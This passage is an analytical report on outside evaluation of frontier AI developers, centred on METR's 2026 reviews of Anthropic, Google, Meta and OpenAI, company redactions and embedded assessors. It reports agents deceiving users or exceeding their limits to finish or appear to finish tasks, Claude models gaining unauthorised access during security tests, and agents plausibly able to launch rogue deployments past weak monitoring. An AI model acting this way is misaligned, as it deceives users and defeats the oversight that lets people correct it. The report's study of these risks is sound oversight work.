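
Li, who helped lead the report, had also co-written *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Casper and colleagues criticised sharply. They thought its milestones were too vague and objected that five of its 17 authors, including Li, had not disclosed ties to AI businesses. Yet Li's group in California supported the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted. People who disagree about when to restrict AI can evidently agree that companies should have to report what they know. Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

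### Leaks, cost and premature rules

The most serious objection to confidential filings is that they might leak. An office that holds unredacted documents from every frontier developer would attract foreign spies, and companies cannot control how well a government protects their files. RUSI (2026) held workshops on the dangers of letting outside evaluators use closed models and produced a matrix that matches types of access to types of risk. This approach is sensible because the risk varies enormously, from a stolen test score that would be of little help to an attacker to stolen weights that would give the attacker the model itself.

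The UK institute's API access is fairly safe by this standard, but it limits what the institute can discover. Governments could make written filings less dangerous by asking companies to submit only results and keep detailed descriptions of safeguards on site, where officials could read them.

Cost is a smaller concern for these laws. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork burdens companies far less than bans do, and that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of the work. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety report. But Casper and colleagues worry too little about the burden on governments. A regulator with a few dozen staff may collect reports that nobody examines closely, and unchecked reports could reassure the public more than they should.

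Rules can also lock in immature methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable systems, and notes that most existing AI standards predate those systems. A law written in 2024 that required a specific biology test might already be useless, since the best models have passed many of the easy tests. A duty to report whichever tests the company ran should last longer. The computation thresholds in the EU and California may still become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

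Some opponents fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people. That answers the political worry well, but it doesn't address how companies will write documents that could later hurt them. A legal duty to report a danger makes silence riskier, and SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A careful lawyer can still produce a report that is accurate and formally complete but nearly useless to a scientist. Officials will detect this only if they can compare the report with the company's own records or inspect the company themselves.

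## METR's 2026 review of four AI companies

In February and March 2026, METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI, although no law required them to. In return, each company could decide which of its private information became public, and could leave the review without the public finding out.

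### METR's funding and its need for access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. Developers cooperated in most of them. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, which it could do because anyone can download the models.

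METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does not charge for its risk assessments.

The companies give METR a significant amount of free use of their models. METR could probably find another donor to pay for this use, but only the developer of an unreleased model can provide access to it. The risk of losing that access therefore threatens METR's independence more than the risk of losing income does.

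Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models with an evaluator that leaked information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company, but it also means fewer people at METR can challenge a colleague's interpretation of the results.

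### From internal models to a public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. METR called the exercise a pilot and worked out much of the procedure with the companies' staff as it went along.

Each company began by giving METR access to its most capable model or models at the time. This included the raw chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes while working on a problem. Ordinary users may get only a summary of it. An assessor reading the raw text can sometimes see that a model had identified its action as against the rules, even if its final answer looks innocent.

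The companies also gave METR private information about what these models could do, how staff used AI, how the companies monitored it, and the pace of progress. Some told METR about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. A trusted intermediary would collect this sort of material.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company read its report and decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after these decisions.

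The companies had no right to approve the public report, although under some earlier arrangements METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication, as a courtesy, and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. The new terms still let a company remove facts about itself, but not rewrite METR's conclusion about the danger.

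The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If time horizons doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest estimate of recent progress, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in those nine weeks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had a similar delay, but it was based only on published evidence, while METR's report was based on the companies' internal models.

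METR chose to assess companies instead of individual models. By the time a developer publishes a system card, its staff may have been using the model for months, and an agent could already have caused trouble inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a company are much more promising for this kind of risk than a single assessment at release. They would also cover unreleased models.

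### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised its evidence around what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR tested the agents on four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges. In MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing the original source code. Agents could complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. METR found that agents did best on software projects where progress is easy to check. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an opponent would do.

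The evidence on motive came from both real incidents and tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted and how much it had tried to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

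METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. That was a good choice, since critics can fairly say that a scenario built to tempt a model shows little about how it acts in real work. The incidents in the review are harder to dismiss, but readers cannot check them all. METR took some from public documents such as system cards, saw others in its own tests, and learned of the rest privately from the companies.

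METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Some of this evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. A member of Anthropic's staff had started that project separately.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly resistant to a company's efforts to find and stop them, but it expected this resistance to grow substantially in the following months.

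METR used the modest word "plausibly" to describe what could have happened. It did not report that agents had escaped, and its finding is not reassurance about the models of December 2026.

### What METR learned from access

METR's March 2026 test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how far a company's internal model can be ahead of public ones. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

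Donahue (2026) noted on 7 April, in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, that the best result for a public model was then about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures are for a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes horizons for an 80% chance, which are shorter for any given model, so comparing one model's 80% figure with another's 50% figure would misstate the gap between them.

On these figures, the internal model's horizon was at least a third longer. The difference is uncertain, because 12 hours lies well inside the confidence interval for Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The Decoder reports that METR thought the test could still show that a much more capable model was ahead of public ones, but was too imprecise at this level to show by how much.

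Outsiders had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon from published scores, with very different results. Donahue predicted 16 hours by comparing the horizons of 14 earlier reasoning models with their scores on other tests. *Over eight months of progress in two* started from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and used a rise in another index to estimate 2.86 further doublings, which gives about 87 hours (12 × 2^2.86).

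METR's test result is more consistent with the lower estimate. The higher one lies outside the test's confidence interval, though the test has too few long tasks for its upper limit to be very reliable. METR added the result to its public page on 8 May. Its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. The evaluators who tested the model could therefore know the result weeks before people trying to estimate it from public data.

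In January 2026 Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer that METR's time-horizon benchmark had become a leading indicator of AI progress although its design was inadequate for that role. METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the result. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

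The companies' private information helps with this weakness. METR learned from it what agents were doing in the companies' everyday engineering, where tasks are very messy, and concluded that agents did a significant amount of that work. A company might exaggerate how useful its agents are, or understate it if it fears regulation, but METR could compare the company's account with its own tests of the same models.

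Access also helped METR judge how much to trust the models' written reasoning. METR learned enough about the design of each company's best model to conclude that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A monitor that reads this text therefore has a good chance of seeing how the model is tackling a hard problem. Outsiders using the finished products could not have established this limit, because developers keep the models' designs secret.

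Training a model to write reasoning that looks clear to people might make that reasoning less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally done this. METR had to trust the companies' statement, because an evaluator would need the training records to confirm it. The same is true of DeepSeek's denial that R1 had copied OpenAI's models.

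### What the companies could remove

A company could remove any non-public information about itself from the public report, or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned such a change only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. At the top of the report, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the cases it notes.

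The statement is useful because it comes from people who saw the full evidence. Without it, readers could not tell whether the removed material supported or contradicted METR's conclusions. But METR also acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these places in the text, so readers cannot tell where the evidence was originally stronger.

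METR could have asked for a note at each gap on what kind of information was missing and why, like those California's law requires. By the autumn it had better terms with at least one company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

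METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies kept it from pressing harder in the pilot. This need influenced both the rules and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, and a careful author with no ties to a company might do the same. But the claims at risk of being cut were the unflattering ones. If METR kept equally weak flattering claims, the report would make the companies look slightly better than the evidence did, even though every sentence was true.

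METR also tried to avoid prompting striking comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. That probably made it easier to get four competitors into the same review, but it also made the report less useful to an official deciding which company to inspect first or a business choosing a supplier. The UK institute's anonymous results have the same drawback.

### A worked example of silent exit

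A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of its private information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list of four companies that finished whether any others had started.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 companies start a review and 30% of them have a serious safety problem. Of the companies with a problem, 60% stay to the end, compared with 95% of those without one.

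| Invented example | Stay | Leave silently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No serious problem | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Total | 845 | 155 | 1,000 |

The share of staying companies that have a serious problem is:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21%

A company's participation is therefore weak evidence that it has no serious problem, lowering the probability of one from 30% to about 21%. But a reader who assumed that the companies in the published report were typical would underestimate the rate of such problems by more than a quarter.

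The public would learn much more from knowing which companies left. In the example, 120 of the 155 companies that leave (77%) have a serious problem. A regulator with their names would know which companies to investigate first, but the names stay private because companies can leave silently.

The distortion depends on how much more often companies with a problem leave than companies without one. If 90% of the companies with a problem stayed, they would make up 29% of the final group, and silent exit would hardly matter. If only 20% stayed, they would make up 8%, and the published report would make a serious problem look rare. Nobody can work out the real rates from a single pilot with four known participants. But a company with bad results had a good opportunity to leave, because it could read METR's private report before it had to commit itself.

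Companies' option to withdraw is a reason not to extend METR's findings about the four remaining companies to the rest of the industry. It doesn't make those findings wrong, since METR examined the four directly, but it may have influenced the review. An evaluator will be more hesitant to dispute a redaction if it knows that the company can leave and take its evidence with it.

### METR's defence and its critics

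METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these limits, and calls the pilot an excellent step towards outside assessments that others could repeat. It considers the lack of a company veto a real improvement. But it says the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability", and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

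This defence is more convincing for one half of the main conclusion, that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, than for the other, that they could not make one highly resistant. Companies have most reason to hide evidence that their agents are dangerous or their safeguards weak, and any such evidence that METR missed would only strengthen the first finding. A single hidden incident or untested model might contradict the second, so readers who rely on it depend heavily on METR's judgement and the companies' honesty.

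METR was less guarded in its *Progress Report*, which it wrote for its supporters. It called the review the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, and said that broad analysis and deep access had let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The claim about access is fair, but the *Progress Report* does not mention that companies could leave the review silently. A donor who read nothing else would be too confident in the process.

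One reader who commented on METR's summary of the report thought the footnote about these limits might be its most important part. The reader praised METR's work but argued that an evaluator in a voluntary system "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is a good description, because a company that refuses METR loses some goodwill and perhaps some useful advice, while METR loses its only way to study that company's internal models. But METR has some power to insist on better terms, since companies benefit from a credible outside assessment and METR's reputation would suffer if it gave up too much to keep them.

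*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary that took METR's findings seriously, complained that no federal framework in the United States requires companies to submit to independent assessments of these internal risks. Requiring this by law would address silent exit directly, because a company could not leave without breaking the law. But government evaluators, like those the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies, might publish less of their findings than METR did.

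Standards could help even without a law. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). An evaluator who can point to an agreed standard can more easily refuse a company that asks for weaker terms, especially if the company's competitors have already accepted the standard.

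METR has since proposed a fuller procedure for working with developers, which would cover a company's internal incidents, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026, but its next large assessment, which ran from August to October, covered only Anthropic.

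## METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR published several assessments of Anthropic in 2026 that used the company's private information. METR's staff read a single internal report for one assessment and spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers for another. The longer investigation helped persuade some forecasters that very powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

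### The February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how Anthropic staff used its models. METR (2026) published a review of this argument in May.

Anthropic supplied private material for the May review, and METR also drew on what it had learned from earlier work. In March, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In the May review, METR tried to mark each place where private evidence informed a conclusion, so readers could tell which judgements they had to take on trust. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

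METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

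METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The absence of such reports is decent evidence about a model with many outside customers, but almost none about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

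METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, so METR wrote a second version of its review to match the corrected report. METR published both versions and recommended the original, which lets readers see the problems an outside reviewer had found.

### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models up to 15 July. One section dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the resulting catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

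Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed that section in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because limited ability is the reason most likely to disappear with the next model.

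METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would have reached the same reassuring result even with a higher risk, the result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this without METR.

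This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, a stronger right than companies had over METR's public report in the four-company pilot. It redacted nothing. In response to its comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but they changed none of their conclusions. The veto is less worrying here than it would be for a favourable review, because Anthropic allowed harsh criticism to be published. But if Anthropic had blocked a review, readers might never have heard of it.

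Even a cooperative company can share only what it knows about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, so METR's reviews that spring could not have taken the case into account. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

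### The November assessment: question and data

In the most ambitious of these projects, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The more each model speeds up work on the next, the less time governments have to prepare.

Outsiders, including METR researcher Thomas Kwa, had used public information to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. Kwa thought internal data would resolve part of the uncertainty. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

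METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, a week after the work ended, and none of the assessments discussed so far was more current.

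The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

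One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict.

### How fast, and how much of it is AI

METR concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

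The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. For an unreleased model, METR could use the date when most employees got access, which put internal and public models on the same timeline.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
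|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty.

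METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the recent pace look more unusual than it is.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On this estimate, if the pace had doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

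In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure can still be compatible with a doubling, because researchers also wait for training runs and other work that AI does not shorten. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the overall gain is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

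If half the work became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, the work overall would be only about 1.8 times faster. The equal split is hypothetical, but it illustrates why a poll about personal productivity is a poor measure of a company's progress.

### The redactions and the August report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR freely published its broadest conclusions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The omitted evidence covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

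Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish called the redacted details commercially sensitive and repeated the company's argument that they could help competitors move faster.

This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a faster race between developers could be dangerous. It is most convincing for the estimates of algorithmic progress, which might reveal which methods work, and less convincing for the forecasts. A government deciding how urgently to act needs to know what the company expects, and Anthropic could probably have published a broad range without revealing the methods it planned to use.

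METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

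The public sentence was literally true of 1.97, but it would lead most readers to imagine a much smaller number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, the private version also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

In a separate review of that section, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the level of acceleration that Anthropic uses as an early warning. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

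### How the estimate entered public debate

News reports began omitting METR's qualifications on the first day. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR's comparison was with a 20-month period, some of it much more than a year earlier. Two weeks later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the study as claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of progress, although METR had attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

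The estimate surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz had already expected rapid progress and changed his expectations only slightly.

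METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and this finding spread even though Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the finding, and Mowshowitz listed it among the central conclusions while regretting the redaction.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the same finding in an argument about whether AI progress could be self-reinforcing. Some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, so progress might slow if developers could not keep increasing the computing power they use for training. Davidson counted METR's statement about bottlenecks as evidence against that possibility. In a version published six days later, he said his view of AI's effect on research depended on taking METR's report "at face value"; forecasters had little choice but to do this or ignore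 the finding.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the forecasters in the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

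The forecasters were right to take the new evidence seriously, because the public models they would otherwise have relied on were already behind those inside the companies. But the forecasts, news stories and commentaries do not independently confirm METR's finding, since they all rely on the same investigation of one company.

### What readers can infer from the hidden evidence

A reader who trusts METR can accept that its staff saw substantial private evidence and still reached the published conclusion. The hidden evidence is unlikely to have plainly contradicted that conclusion, because METR's reputation depends on its honesty and it disclosed where the redactions mattered.

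The redactions may not matter much to readers assessing the headline estimate. METR's overall range, from about 1.3 to 3, is nearly as wide as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 it published for the index alone. Mowshowitz says adding recent internal models to the index raised the main estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9. The private evidence may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real, but it did not produce a precise figure.

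Readers must take the claims about causes and the future much more on trust. They cannot reconstruct the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and they can see even less of the evidence on bottlenecks. A forecaster should therefore give the finding about bottlenecks less weight than the measured rise in test scores, although that finding may matter more for the forecast.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described the problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepted that outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, because a good report would let them form their own. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the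 company.

The November assessment falls well short of that standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An honest assessor's word is good evidence that a company's records contain a certain number, but weaker evidence for an interpretation on which members of the assessor's own team disagreed.

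It is also hard to guess which way Anthropic's choices might have biased the result, because a company may welcome a report that its research is speeding up if it is preparing to sell shares, but not if it is worried about regulation. A second team could help by studying the same private data without knowing METR's answer. Mowshowitz endorsed another suggestion, that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would give legislators the missing evidence, but scientists would not necessarily get it.

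Public models allow a partial check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's tests of abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, the models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer could mark, but did worse on tasks that called for judgement. The models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with a doubling on well-specified tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that all of AI research has sped up equally.

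### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced an arrangement with METR as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside the company similar to an employee's. Anthropic wanted evaluators to see what it kept private for security and commercial reasons, and to publish their evidence and conclusions.

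In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements differ mainly in how broadly the assessors can investigate.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
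| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each group publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic's terms are better suited to finding problems that nobody expected, because METR does not have to say in advance what it will investigate. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more groups with different skills, and a bad relationship with one of them would matter less. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

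The value of both arrangements depends on how the companies use their right to redact. A redaction can be "narrow" in purpose and still remove a lot of text. Three weeks after promising narrow redactions, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from an assessment that METR had begun before the announcement.

Delaying publication can also do harm. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay, the length of task that the best agents can complete might double before the assessment appeared, by METR's fastest estimate of that growth. An assessor could reduce the harm by publishing a short conclusion immediately and the details later.

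Continued access would also let assessors check whether a company had fixed the problems they found. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how it monitored its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have more power, because a bank cannot refuse their requests or end their visit. However, they usually keep their detailed findings confidential, whereas METR publishes.

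Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, with no shares in the company they assess and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it needs companies to give it access. In the November assessment, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### The January 2026 auditing proposal

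In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside auditors would have deep and secure access to a developer's private information. They would rigorously verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal sets out four assurance levels, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

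The levels would let an assessor state how well a conclusion is protected against deception. Embedded access provides the continuity that the highest level requires, but not the protection against deception. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. METR's staff now see far more, but in the November assessment Anthropic could still decline requests and drop the check on computing power. An auditor at the highest level would need another way to get withheld records, or would have to report that the company had failed that part of the audit.

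Cotra doubts that verification should come first. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and researchers have not agreed on methods for measuring the danger or standards for managing it. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find, as scientists do.

The lack of a settled science of misalignment is a good objection to auditing a broad claim such as "the risk is low". METR agreed with Anthropic on that claim but rejected much of the company's reasoning. The objection is weaker for factual claims, because auditors don't need a settled science to check how a company divides its computing power, whether it has repaired its monitoring, or whether its public report matches the private one.
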